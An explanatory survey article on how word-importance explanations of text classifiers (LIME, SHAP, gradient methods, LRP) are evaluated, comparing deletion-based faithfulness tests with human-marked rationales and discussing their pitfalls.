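# Evaluating explanations of text classifiers without a large set of human-marked important words

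## What a word-importance explanation is and what checking one requires

A text classifier is a model that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a document. Classifiers commonly sort film reviews into positive and negative, newsgroup posts by topic, and online comments into toxic and harmless. Most are neural networks, and a person cannot tell from the numbers inside a neural network why a document received its label. An explanation method partly answers this question by giving each word in the document an importance score, a number that represents the word's contribution to the label. Software usually displays the scores as coloured highlights over the text.

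Such scores are easy to produce but hard to check, because checking them requires independent knowledge of which words mattered. There are very few large collections of documents in which people have marked those words, since marking is slow and two people who mark the same document often choose different words.

### Scoring the words of one review

Take the review "The plot is thin, but the acting is magical. 7 / 10", which has twelve words if the numbers and the slash count as words. Suppose a classifier labels it positive with a confidence of 0.90, confidence being the probability that the classifier gives to its own label. The most direct method, leave-one-out, deletes one word, runs the classifier again and takes the fall in confidence as the word's score:

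$$s_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without word } i)$$

where $f(x)$ is the confidence on the full text. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

| Deleted word | Confidence afterwards | Importance score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| magical | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| / | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| acting | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| plot | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| The, is, the, is (one at a time) | 0.90 | 0.00 |
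| but | 0.92 | −0.02 |
| thin | 0.95 | −0.05 |

A negative score means that the word counted against the label. Deleting "thin", for example, raises the confidence in "positive". *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) describes the general idea of measuring a piece of the input by how much erasing it harms the decision. This method requires one run of the classifier per word. It also misses words that can stand in for each other. If "magical" and the rating would each be enough for the label, deleting either one changes nothing, so both score zero.

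LIME gets round this by deleting many words at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, delete random subsets of the words, record the classifier's output on each damaged copy, and fit a simple linear model $g$ to those outputs:

$$\min_g \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2$$

Here $z$ is a damaged copy and $\pi_x(z)$ is a weight that grows with its closeness to the original. Each word's coefficient in $g$ is its importance score, and at most $K$ words can have non-zero coefficients, which keeps the explanation short enough to understand. SHAP, a closely related method, scores a word by its average effect over all the orders in which the words could be added to the text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, treats SHAP's usual estimator as the same regression with different weights.

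### Methods that use the inside of the network

Leave-one-out and LIME need only the classifier's output, but other methods need its internal values. A neural classifier first replaces each word with a vector of numbers, called its embedding. The gradient gives the rate at which the class score changes with each of those numbers. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the gradient to draw saliency maps of images. The method extends an idea from linear models, where the size of a feature's weight shows how much that feature matters. Near any given input, a deep network behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the gradient.

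Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, carried the idea over to text. A word has as many gradient values as its embedding has dimensions, so a further rule has to turn them into one score. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, gives the length of the gradient vector as one such rule:

$$s_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \rVert$$

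with $x_i$ now the embedding of word $i$. A length is never negative, so this score measures how sensitive the output is to "thin" and to "magical" without separating the word that lowered it from the word that raised it. Gradient times input keeps the sign. It multiplies the gradient by the embedding, dimension by dimension, and adds up the products:

$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

The gradient alone can mislead, as an example from Li and colleagues shows. All three of their networks gave "hate" a high score in "I hate the movie". In "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest network gave high scores only to words in the second clause. Yet it labelled the whole sentence very negative and the second clause on its own positive. The opening clause must have decided the label, even though none of its words had a high score.

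A gradient misses decisive words when the output has levelled off. Let $a$ stand for "magical" and $b$ for the rating, each 1 when present and 0 when absent, and let the class score be $a+b$, capped at 1. When both are present, the sum is 2, so a small change in $a$ or $b$ doesn't affect the score. The gradient is therefore zero, and so is gradient times input. Deleting either one leaves the score at 1, so leave-one-out also gives zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) call this problem saturation and illustrate it with a similar small network in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*.

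The remedy is to compare the input with a neutral baseline instead of with its near neighbours. Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, follows a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and accumulates the gradient on the way:

$$s_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

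For text, they suggest a baseline in which every embedding is zero. In the example with $a$ and $b$, the output rises over the first half of the line, where the gradient for each is 1, and stays flat over the second half, so $a$ and $b$ each receive a score of 0.5. The two scores sum to 1, which equals the difference between the output on the input and the output on the baseline. This property is called completeness.

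DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues propose, also gives 0.5 to each and needs only one backward pass. It measures how much each unit's value differs from its value on a reference input, then divides the difference in the output among the inputs so that the shares add up to that difference.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides up the class score itself. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, adapted it to text. The score starts at the output, and each unit $k$ passes its share $R_k$ down to the units $j$ that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed, $z_{jk}$:

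$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\,R_k$$

A unit with relevance 2 that received 3 from one unit and 1 from another passes 1.5 back to the first and 0.5 to the second. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and at the input layer the relevances of a word's embedding add up to one signed score. LRP is closer to the gradient methods than it looks. Shrikumar and colleagues cite work showing that the original LRP rules, apart from adjustments for numerical stability, equal gradient times input up to a scaling factor. Sarpong and Commey state the equivalence only for networks without constant terms whose units replace negative values with zero.

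Grad-CAM comes from image classification, where *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced it for convolutional networks. Such a network slides small filters along its input, and each filter $k$ yields a map $A^k$ of how strongly it responded at each position. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the positions of a map to get a weight $\alpha_k$ for the filter, then scores position $i$ by

$$L_i = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_i\Big)$$

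The scores are coarse because each position in a text classifier covers a window of several words, and a further step has to spread the window's score over those words.

Many networks contain attention layers, which mix the vectors of different words in proportions that the network computes for each document. Some researchers use these proportions, called attention weights, as importance scores, which requires no extra computation. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) calls attention-based methods simple but often unreliable. One reason, reported by Sarpong and Commey, is that quite different attention weights can produce nearly the same prediction.

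Most of these methods date from between 2013 and 2017, but they are still used on newer models than the ones they were first tried on. *PLEX* (2025), which proposes a faster way of scoring words for classifiers built on large language models, describes LIME and SHAP as widely used. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies a version of LRP to the failures of large language models. These models can also give their reasons in prose, which is a different kind of explanation from a score for each word. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) points to extensive evidence that these written reasons often fail to reflect how the model reached its decision.

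### Why the methods disagree

The methods often give different answers for the same classifier and text. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a sentence from a film review in which the word "eastwood" had the highest score by gradient length, the lowest by gradient times input and by LIME, and a middling one by Integrated Gradients. A developer who suspected that the classifier gave too much weight to famous names would have learned nothing from these scores. Sarpong and Commey cite a broader comparison, of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both ranked the words in the same order.

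Some of the disagreement comes from the methods' definitions and would remain even if the scores were computed exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the output equals the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero. Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to the input at 1, because only that input limits the output. SHAP averages over the orders of adding the inputs, which splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective, and choosing between them seems hard without first saying what the scores are for.

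### From scores to marked words

A person who marks a document chooses some words and leaves the rest unmarked. To compare an explanation with these marks, researchers must turn its scores into a set of words, usually in one of two ways. They can mark every word that scores above a threshold. In the table above, a threshold of 0.15 gives "7", "10" and "magical". Or they can mark the $k$ highest-scoring words. With $k=2$ these are "7" and "10", and $k=5$ adds "magical", "/" and "acting". If they rank words by the size of the score and ignore its sign, "thin" replaces "acting" in fifth place, so the set for $k=5$ includes a word that counted against the label.

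Both rules have drawbacks. A threshold lets the number of marked words vary with the document, which seems right, but it depends on the scale of the scores, and a fall in confidence and an LRP relevance are in different units. A quantile avoids this problem. Simonyan and colleagues used one to cut objects out of images, taking the pixels above the 95 per cent quantile of each map as a sample of the object. A top-$k$ rule is just as easy to apply across methods, but it marks the same number of words whether one word or thirty decided the label. Bastings and colleagues could set $k$ to the true number of decisive words only because they had put those words into the texts themselves. Otherwise the cut-off is a guess, and it may account for part of any measured difference between two methods.

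### Three senses of "important word"

The literature uses "important" in at least three senses, and whether the marks on the review are good depends on which sense is meant.

A word can be important to a reader. If asked why the review is positive, a reader would probably point to "magical", perhaps to "acting is magical", and might add the rating.

A word can be typical of a class in the data. "Magical" presumably appears more often in positive reviews than in negative ones, and so may "acting", though it isn't a word of praise. *Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words* (2017) finds such words with a linear classifier, in which a large positive weight marks a word as evidence for the class. Each word has one weight for the whole collection, so the weight of "magical" stays the same in "Nothing about this film is magical", where a reader would interpret the word quite differently.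 Ribeiro and colleagues similarly note that features that matter to a classifier globally may not matter in a particular case, and vice versa.

Finally, a word can be one the classifier used. In the table, this is mainly the rating. Bastings and colleagues cite two studies in which sentiment classifiers trained on film reviews had learned to largely ignore the rest of any review that contained a phrase like "7 / 10" or "3 out of 10".

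The senses are easy to confuse because they often coincide, but Ribeiro and colleagues describe a case where they differ. Their classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and labelled 94 per cent of the test posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The word was therefore typical of the class and the classifier used it, but no reader would give it as a reason. An explanation that marked "Posting" was correct about the classifier but would not have matched the words a reader marked.

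Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the classifier did, while plausibility is how well it matches the reason a person would give. Plausibility can be checked against what people say. Faithfulness is harder to check, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) observes that most work either defines it informally or replaces it with a particular test.

A poor result on a test is also ambiguous. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish between faults in the explanation method, faults in the classifier, and side effects of altering the data. If an explanation of the film review marks "7" but not "magical", the method may have failed, or the explanation may be correct because the classifier doesn't use the prose. They therefore abandoned tests and argued from mathematical properties such as completeness.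 Those properties narrow the choice of method, but a developer cannot use them to determine whether the marks on a given review are right.

### Counting agreement

Once an explanation and a standard are both sets of marked words, three measures compare them. Precision is the share of the explanation's marked words that the standard also marks. Recall is the share of the standard's marked words that the explanation finds. Cohen's kappa is the agreement between two sets of marks after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

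$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of words on which the two agree, whether both marked the word or both left it alone, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each had marked the same number of words at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Suppose two markers each choose 20 words from a text of 100, and 10 of the choices are the same. The markers agree on the 10 words they both chose and the 70 that neither chose, so $p_o = 0.80$. By chance they would both mark a word with probability $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$ and both skip it with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, so $p_e = 0.68$. Kappa is $(0.80-0.68)/(1-0.68) = 0.375$. If one marker serves as the standard for the other, precision and recall are both $10/20 = 0.5$.

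The raw figure of 0.80 overstates the pair's agreement because most words in any text are unimportant and nearly everyone leaves them unmarked. A marker who chose no words would also agree with the other on 80 words out of 100, and kappa would be zero. Precision and recall ignore the words that both skip, but they depend on how many words the explanation marks. An explanation that marked 40 words, including all 20 in the standard, would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5.

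In the film review, suppose a reader marks "acting" and "magical", and the explanation, with its threshold of 0.15, marks "7", "10" and "magical". Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and kappa is 0.25. These scores are low even though the example was set up so that the explanation describes the classifier correctly. The choice of standard matters more than the choice of formula, because no formula can correct for a standard that measures something other than how the classifier works.

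Researchers have checked word-importance explanations in four ways. Deletion tests remove words in order of importance score and measure how much accuracy or confidence the classifier loses. Human marks are the words or phrases that annotators select as their reasons for a label. Pseudo ground truth, used in the 2022 IDC benchmark, replaces human marks with labels computed from an ordinary classification dataset. Constructed ground truth comes from texts that researchers build so that they know in advance which words or passages decide the label.

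## Judging explanations by lost accuracy or confidence

Deletion tests assume that removing the words that decided a label will greatly reduce the classifier's accuracy or confidence. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) identify this principle behind all six measures they study, which differ only in how they calculate the reduction.

Such tests have strong advantages. Nobody has to mark any words, so a developer can run them on as many documents as the classifier can process. They need only the classifier's output, so they work on any kind of classifier. Most importantly, they measure the classifier rather than a reader's opinion of the text. In *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human marks, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) point out that agreement with those marks does not establish that the model relied on the marked words. In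 the film review ending "7 / 10", deleting "7" lowers the classifier's confidence by a third, and the test detects this drop whether or not a reader would have marked "7".

These advantages probably explain why deletion became the usual test. Zhou and Shah call two versions of it, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, by far the most widely used measures. The 2022 IDC benchmark was designed as an alternative, but it also includes a removal check.

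### Four ways to count the loss

Let $T_k$ be the $k$ highest-scoring words of a document $x$, $U_k$ its $k$ lowest-scoring words, and $x \setminus T_k$ the document without the words in $T_k$. The confidence $f$ is always the classifier's confidence in the label it gave the full text, even if it would label the text differently after words are removed.

Intrinsic validation removes the top $k$ words from each of $m$ documents and computes the accuracy on what remains:

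$$A(k)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(x_i\setminus T_k)=y_i\big]$$

Here $\hat y$ is the classifier's label, $y_i$ is the correct label, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Explanations are better if the accuracy falls faster as $k$ grows.

Another measure works from the bottom of the ranking. It gives the share of documents whose confidence rises when the $k$ lowest-scoring words go:

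$$R(k)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i\setminus U_k)>f(x_i)\big]$$

DeYoung and colleagues define comprehensiveness and sufficiency for a single document:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus T_k)\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(T_k)$$

Comprehensiveness is the confidence a classifier loses when the words an explanation ranks highest are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the confidence it loses when only those words are kept, so lower is better. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) reverses the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, so anyone comparing figures across papers needs to check which sign each paper uses.

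The following invented figures cover all four measures. A classifier has labelled four reviews correctly as positive or negative, and $k$ is 3.

| Review | Full text | Without top 3 words | Only top 3 words | Without bottom 3 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ("The plot is thin …") | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

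Removing the top words lowers confidence below 0.5 for A and B and changes their labels, so accuracy drops from 100 to 50 per cent. Removing the bottom words raises confidence in three of the four reviews, or 75 per cent. Comprehensiveness is 0.65, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.10, with an average of 0.30. Sufficiency is 0.05, 0.10, −0.01 and 0.06, with an average of 0.05. The negative value for C means that the classifier was slightly more confident with three words alone than with the whole review.

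Comprehensiveness includes the loss of confidence in D, but accuracy doesn't, because the label stays the same. The confidence-rise measure depends heavily on whether the scores have a sign. In review A, the three lowest signed scores belong to "thin", "but" and a word that scored zero, and deleting a word that counted against the label raises the confidence. A method that reports only sizes, such as gradient length, would rank words like "the" and "is" lowest, and deleting those doesn't change the confidence. The method would do badly on this measure even if it had ranked every word correctly by size.

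The evaluator must also choose $k$, and DeYoung and colleagues offer two ways to do so. One sets $k$ to the average number of words that people marked in the dataset, so the test still depends on human marks. The other removes the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words in turn and averages the results. Most later work has used the second method or a similar one.

These numbers have no natural scale, so DeYoung and colleagues also scored words at random for comparison. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for random scores. The test can reveal little about explanations of a poor classifier, such as the one for reports of medical trials, where comprehensiveness was 0.006 for LIME and −0.001 for random scores.

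### When one word can replace another

Suppose a review calls a film "great" and later "superb". The classifier's confidence in its label is 0.95 if at least one of these words is present and 0.50 if both are missing.

| Words marked by the explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| great | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| film | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| great, film | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| great, superb | 0.45 | 0.00 |

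Marking "great" earns no better a comprehensiveness score than marking "film", although "great" is decisive and "film" is irrelevant. Zhou and Shah use a similar sentence to raise this problem with a measure that deletes only the word ranked most important and records whether the label changes. In their experiment on sentences from film reviews, deleting that word changed the label in only 10 to 26 per cent of cases, depending on the explanation method.

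The usual reply is to delete more words. Once "great" and "superb" are both gone, the confidence falls, and a ranking that puts them at the top scores well. Zhou and Shah accept this as a defence of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. It works less well for very short and very long texts. In a sentence of 20 words, the top 1 per cent and the top 5 per cent both come to one word if the tester rounds up, so two of the five steps still delete only a single word. Long reviews may contain dozens of words that can stand in for each other. When Hsia and colleagues removed the top 10 per cent of words from film reviews, their classifier still had an average confidence of 77.7 per cent in its original label. Redundancy could explain this result, but so could explanations that missed the decisive words.

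Sufficiency does separate "great" from "film", but an explanation needs only one adequate reason to score perfectly, and finding the other doesn't improve its score. An explanation that marks only "great" is therefore perfect by sufficiency and worthless by the other measure, and the two measures can rank explanation methods in opposite orders. Which measure matters more depends on the user. Someone checking whether a classifier relies on a forbidden word needs all the reasons, because one that is redundant in this document could decide how the next is classified.

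### Texts with gaps

Without its top three words, the film review ends "but the acting is. /". The classifier's training data had no texts like that, so its confidence may fall because the evidence is gone or because the text is strange.

When removing words lowers a classifier's accuracy or confidence, a common complaint is that the cause is unclear because the classifier was not trained on texts with missing words. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this complaint needs a better argument. They reply that, for a single trained classifier, removing the words clearly caused the fall. Whether the output would have fallen if the training data had included texts with missing words is a question about a different classifier.

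Their own argument is that people expect the score to reflect what the classifier learned from data. On texts unlike any in training, though, the classifier's output depends partly on the random numbers the network started from and on settings its designers chose for other reasons. In their example, a classifier learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain a prediction, the tester replaces the only word with a mask, a symbol that stands for a missing word. Every explanation then compares the prediction with the classifier's output on a bare mask, which no training example determined.

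Hsia and colleagues raised a classifier's comprehensiveness score without changing the explanations or its performance on real reviews. They trained a detector to recognise whether a text was an original, the top words alone, or an original without its top words, and added it to an ordinary classifier as a wrapper. The classifier handled originals as usual. When the detector found a text without its top words, the wrapper returned a confidence of zero in the original label, and when it found the top words alone, the wrapper returned full confidence. On film reviews with attention weights as the explanation, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Randomly chosen words scored 0.65 with the wrapper, higher than the 0.38 LIME scored without it.

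The wrapper is a deliberate trick that ordinary training is very unlikely to produce. Still, a measure that can rise fivefold while everything on real texts stays the same is a poor basis for ranking explanation methods. The test arguably measured the wrapped classifier correctly, since the classifier does respond differently to deletion, but it does so only on texts that no user will ever submit.

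### Masking, filling and retraining

The mildest remedy is to remove words in a way that disturbs the classifier less. Hase and colleagues compared five ways: cutting the word out and closing the gap, replacing it with a mask symbol, setting its embedding to zero, making the network's attention layers ignore its position, and filling the gap with words proposed by a language model. They trained classifiers from BERT and RoBERTa, then standard language models for text classification, with ten random starting points each. The tasks were to identify the sentiment of film-review sentences and to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They removed the same randomly chosen 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the words with each method, so they took higher accuracy as a sign that the damaged texts were less strange to the classifier.

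Using the mask symbol and ignoring the deleted words' positions worked best. Zero embeddings lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than the mask symbol did, and cutting words out lowered it by up to 5 points more than ignoring their positions. Filling the gaps produces the most natural text, but was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. Part of that difference may come from the set-up. According to the *Supplement to “The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods”*, the other methods used a majority vote over ten random deletions per text, while filling, which was over ten times slower, used only one deletion.

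Filling also changes what the test measures. In the survey by Sarpong and Commey, an absent feature is either set to a reference value or averaged over the values that the rest of the input makes likely. These two definitions agree only if the features are independent, which words in a sentence are not. A language model might fill "the acting is …" with "superb", and the confidence would hardly move. "Magical" would then seem unimportant, but only because the context made a word of praise likely.

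Hase and colleagues and Hsia and colleagues describe a more drastic procedure called ROAR, in which researchers delete the top-scoring words from both the training and the test documents, train a new classifier on the result and measure its accuracy. The new classifier has been trained on texts with missing words, so they are no longer unfamiliar input, but Hsia and colleagues object that it is not the classifier that needed explaining. Hase and colleagues add that the procedure can judge only a large set of explanations together, not the explanation of a single document. Retraining also makes the problem of redundant words worse, because a new classifier trained without "great" can learn from "superb", even if the old one ignored it.

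Another proposal, EVAL-X, leaves the original classifier unchanged and judges explanations with a separate model trained on randomly masked texts. It was meant to catch explanations that encode the label in their choice of tokens, for instance by marking a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. Hsia and colleagues constructed two explanation methods that encode the label this way and got the best possible EVAL-X scores. Even when explanations don't encode the label, the separate model may respond to words that the original classifier ignores.

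### Training the classifier on masked texts

Hase and colleagues prefer to train the classifier to handle missing words. To each training batch, they add a copy of every text with the same label but with all but 5 to 50 per cent of its words hidden at random. This lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and the largest loss reported in their supplement was about 1.5 points. Accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the ways of removing words almost disappeared.

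The deletion scores also changed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52 points with ordinary training to 36 with training on masked texts. The score for the best of many randomly drawn word sets fell from 56 to 32. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar texts had inflated the earlier figures, because it is easier to push a classifier's confidence to 0 or 1 on inputs it never learned to handle. The scores may also have fallen because a classifier trained on texts with most words missing learns to use whatever evidence remains, and so depends less on any small set of words. Comparing the two classifiers does not show how much each reason contributes.

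*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an explanation faithful only if its scores predict the effect of a change to the input within a stated tolerance, and only if that kind of change appeared in the model's training. Common deletion tests fail the second condition when they use zero vectors or arbitrary masks. Guide Labs, which wrote the paper, built its language model Steerling-8B to meet that condition. The model is trained to reconstruct texts in which anywhere from none to all of the words are masked, so masking a word is a kind of change that appeared in training. A word's importance is then its leave-one-out score, computed by replacing the word with a mask.

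This approach directly answers the objection about strange texts, and its range of masking covers both the few words removed to measure comprehensiveness and the many removed to measure sufficiency. It doesn't solve the problem of redundancy, since "great" and "superb" would each still score zero. It also requires control over training. The paper recommends building in the constraint from the start and expects weaker guarantees if it is added later, so the approach is little help to someone checking an existing classifier.

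### Searching for the highest score

If a high deletion score makes an explanation good, a developer could search directly for the explanation with the highest score instead of using LIME or gradient methods. Zhou and Shah call a measure solvable if such a search is possible. All the measures in their study are solvable in principle, because computing them takes only the text, the explanation and the classifier's output, which the developer already has. Two of the measures need no search. One records whether deleting the word ranked most important changes the label, and the other correlates the importance scores with the loss from deleting each word separately. Leave-one-out is optimal on both by definition, because it uses those losses as its importance scores.

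For comprehensiveness and sufficiency only the order of the words matters, so a text of $L$ words has at most $L!$ different results. That is about $10^{17}$ for their average sentence of 19 words, far too many to try. But both measures are sums in which each term depends only on which words are at the top so far, so a partly finished ranking already has a partial score. Beam search uses this:

1. Try every word in first place and keep the $B$ rankings with the best partial scores.
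2. Extend each of these with every remaining word in the next place, and again keep the best $B$.
3. Continue until every word has a place, then take the best complete ranking.

Zhou and Shah set $B$ to 100 and searched for the largest difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, using a RoBERTa classifier of film-review sentences. The search beat every existing method on both measures. With $B=1$, it took 0.38 seconds per sentence, compared with 4.75 for LIME, and still scored higher.

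The concern is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise it. The search might find words whose deletion changes the classifier's output in one odd fragment and nowhere else. Zhou and Shah checked this in several ways. They measured the share of words that must be removed before the label changes, which the search did not optimise. The search needed to remove 25.2 per cent and LIME 28.1 per cent. When they shuffled the rankings with random noise, the search's advantage shrank only slightly faster than the other methods' did, and the search stayed ahead.

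Their most informative check used texts with known answers. They gave each text a random label, so that its original words predicted nothing, and then planted evidence for that label. They inserted a word such as "terrible" or "excellent", inserted a whole sentence, or replaced common words according to the label, for instance using "a" for one class and "the" for the other. A classifier trained on these texts has to use the planted words to do well. The table compares deletion scores on the ordinary sentences with precision on the texts with planted words. If a text has k planted words, precision is the share of the k top-ranked words that were planted.

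| Method | Compreh. | Suff. | Sentence inserted in both classes | Sentence inserted in one class | Words replaced in both classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
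| Gradient length | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

When single words were inserted, beam search, LIME and leave-one-out found all of them. When whole sentences were inserted in only one class, beam search was clearly best. Deleting the inserted sentence then makes the text typical of the other class, and comprehensiveness gives high scores to deletions that do this. When both classes had inserted sentences, deleting them left a text typical of neither class, and beam search did worse than LIME. Gradient length had by far the worst deletion scores of any real method, but its precision was within 0.02 of the best when sentences were inserted in both classes.

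Optimising a deletion score therefore gave sensible explanations, which counts in favour of deletion tests. But the highest-scoring explanations were not reliably the best at recovering the words that mattered. Zhou and Shah also deleted words outright from the texts they gave to a classifier with ordinary training, and the results of Hase and colleagues suggest that this makes high scores easier to find. In their experiments, drawing random word sets and keeping the best one beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. On the sentence-pair task, their best search reached a sufficiency of −1.65 points with an ordinary classifier, so a fragment could do as well as the whole text. With a classifier trained on masked texts, the same search got no lower than 14.16.

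Solvability also weakens any claim that a new explanation method is better because it scores higher on a deletion test. Conversely, Zhou and Shah note, one can build a measure that ranks any given explanation method first by scoring other explanations on their distance from that method's output. The planted words avoid this problem because whoever produces the explanation doesn't have the answer. For ordinary classifiers, where no such answer exists, Zhou and Shah recommend measuring whether an explanation helps people do something useful, such as finding a spurious pattern before the classifier is deployed.

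### Testing the tests against random scores

Deletion tests can contradict each other on a single sentence. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, give the example "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's explanation ranked last of four on sufficiency, and leave-one-out's ranked first. The result was the opposite when the explanations were ranked by the share of words that must be removed before the label changes.

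To decide which tests to trust, Chan and colleagues estimated what they call diagnosticity, the probability that a test gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. Nobody knows which of two real explanations is more faithful, so they paired explanations from LIME, leave-one-out and gradient methods with randomly generated ones, assuming the real explanation is nearly always more faithful. They used 8,000 pairs for each of three datasets and two kinds of classifier, a BERT-based model and a small convolutional network.

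| Test | Real method scored better, BERT (%) | Same, convolutional network (%) | Classifier runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5.0 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5.0 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3 | 74.9 | 87.1 |
| Correlation of score and loss | 66.9 | 71.0 | 87.1 |
| Share of words deleted before the label changes | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39.4 |
| Label changes when the top word goes | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1.0 |

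Monotonicity adds words from least to most important and checks that the classifier's confidence rises as the importance scores do. The figures in the last row are very low mostly because of ties, since deleting one word seldom changes the label for either explanation. Counting deletions until the label changes works poorly for positive reviews if the classifier would label an empty text positive, because their label then rarely changes however good the explanation is. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which were the most diagnostic on average and needed only five runs.

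The recommendation is sound within limits, but telling a real method from random numbers is a minimal requirement, and the best test still failed to do so in almost a quarter of pairs. The test may have been right in some of those pairs, since a real method can produce a bad explanation. Chan and colleagues prove that their estimate is off by less than the probability that the assumed order is wrong. If that probability were 10 per cent, the error could be larger than the 3-point difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency on BERT.

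Results on monotonicity also depend on how it is calculated. Zhou and Shah tested a version that correlates the classifier's confidence with the order in which words are added instead of with the words' scores, and random explanations did best. They attribute this to words that count against the label. A good explanation gives these words the lowest scores, so they are added first and the confidence dips before it climbs. Adding words in random order raises the confidence more steadily.

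## Judging explanations by words that people mark

Chan and colleagues had to test deletion measures against random explanations because nobody could tell which of two real explanations was better. Human marks, the words that annotators select as reasons for a label, provide a reference answer to compare explanations against.

The argument for this standard is that people read explanations. A moderator deciding whether to overrule a classifier that called a comment toxic checks whether the highlighted words justify the label. If the highlights fall on a comma and the word "of", they don't help her decide, however accurately they describe the network. *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (Schmidt and Biessmann, 2019) describes a consensus in the conceptual literature that good explanations overlap with human intuitions. Comparing highlights with human marks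 measures this overlap directly, whereas a deletion test can give a perfect score to words that no reader would recognise as a reason.

Human marks also avoid some of the problems of deletion. Counting shared words doesn't require running the classifier on texts with gaps, so a wrapper that detects such texts can't raise the score. An explanation also gets credit for both words in a redundant pair such as "great" and "superb", provided the annotators marked both. One set of marks on a review can also be reused for any number of explanation methods. In contrast, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, showed people only the highest-scoring words and asked them to guess the label, a test that needs new answers for every explanation method and classifier.

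The words people mark carry most of the evidence. In *A Fine-grained Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Neural NLP*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022) gave a RoBERTa classifier only the marked words of English sentiment texts. It labelled 92.4 per cent of the texts correctly, compared with 93.8 per cent when it had the full texts. The classifier may still use other words when it has the full text, so Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni warn that a mismatch with human marks does not always mean the explanation method is wrong.

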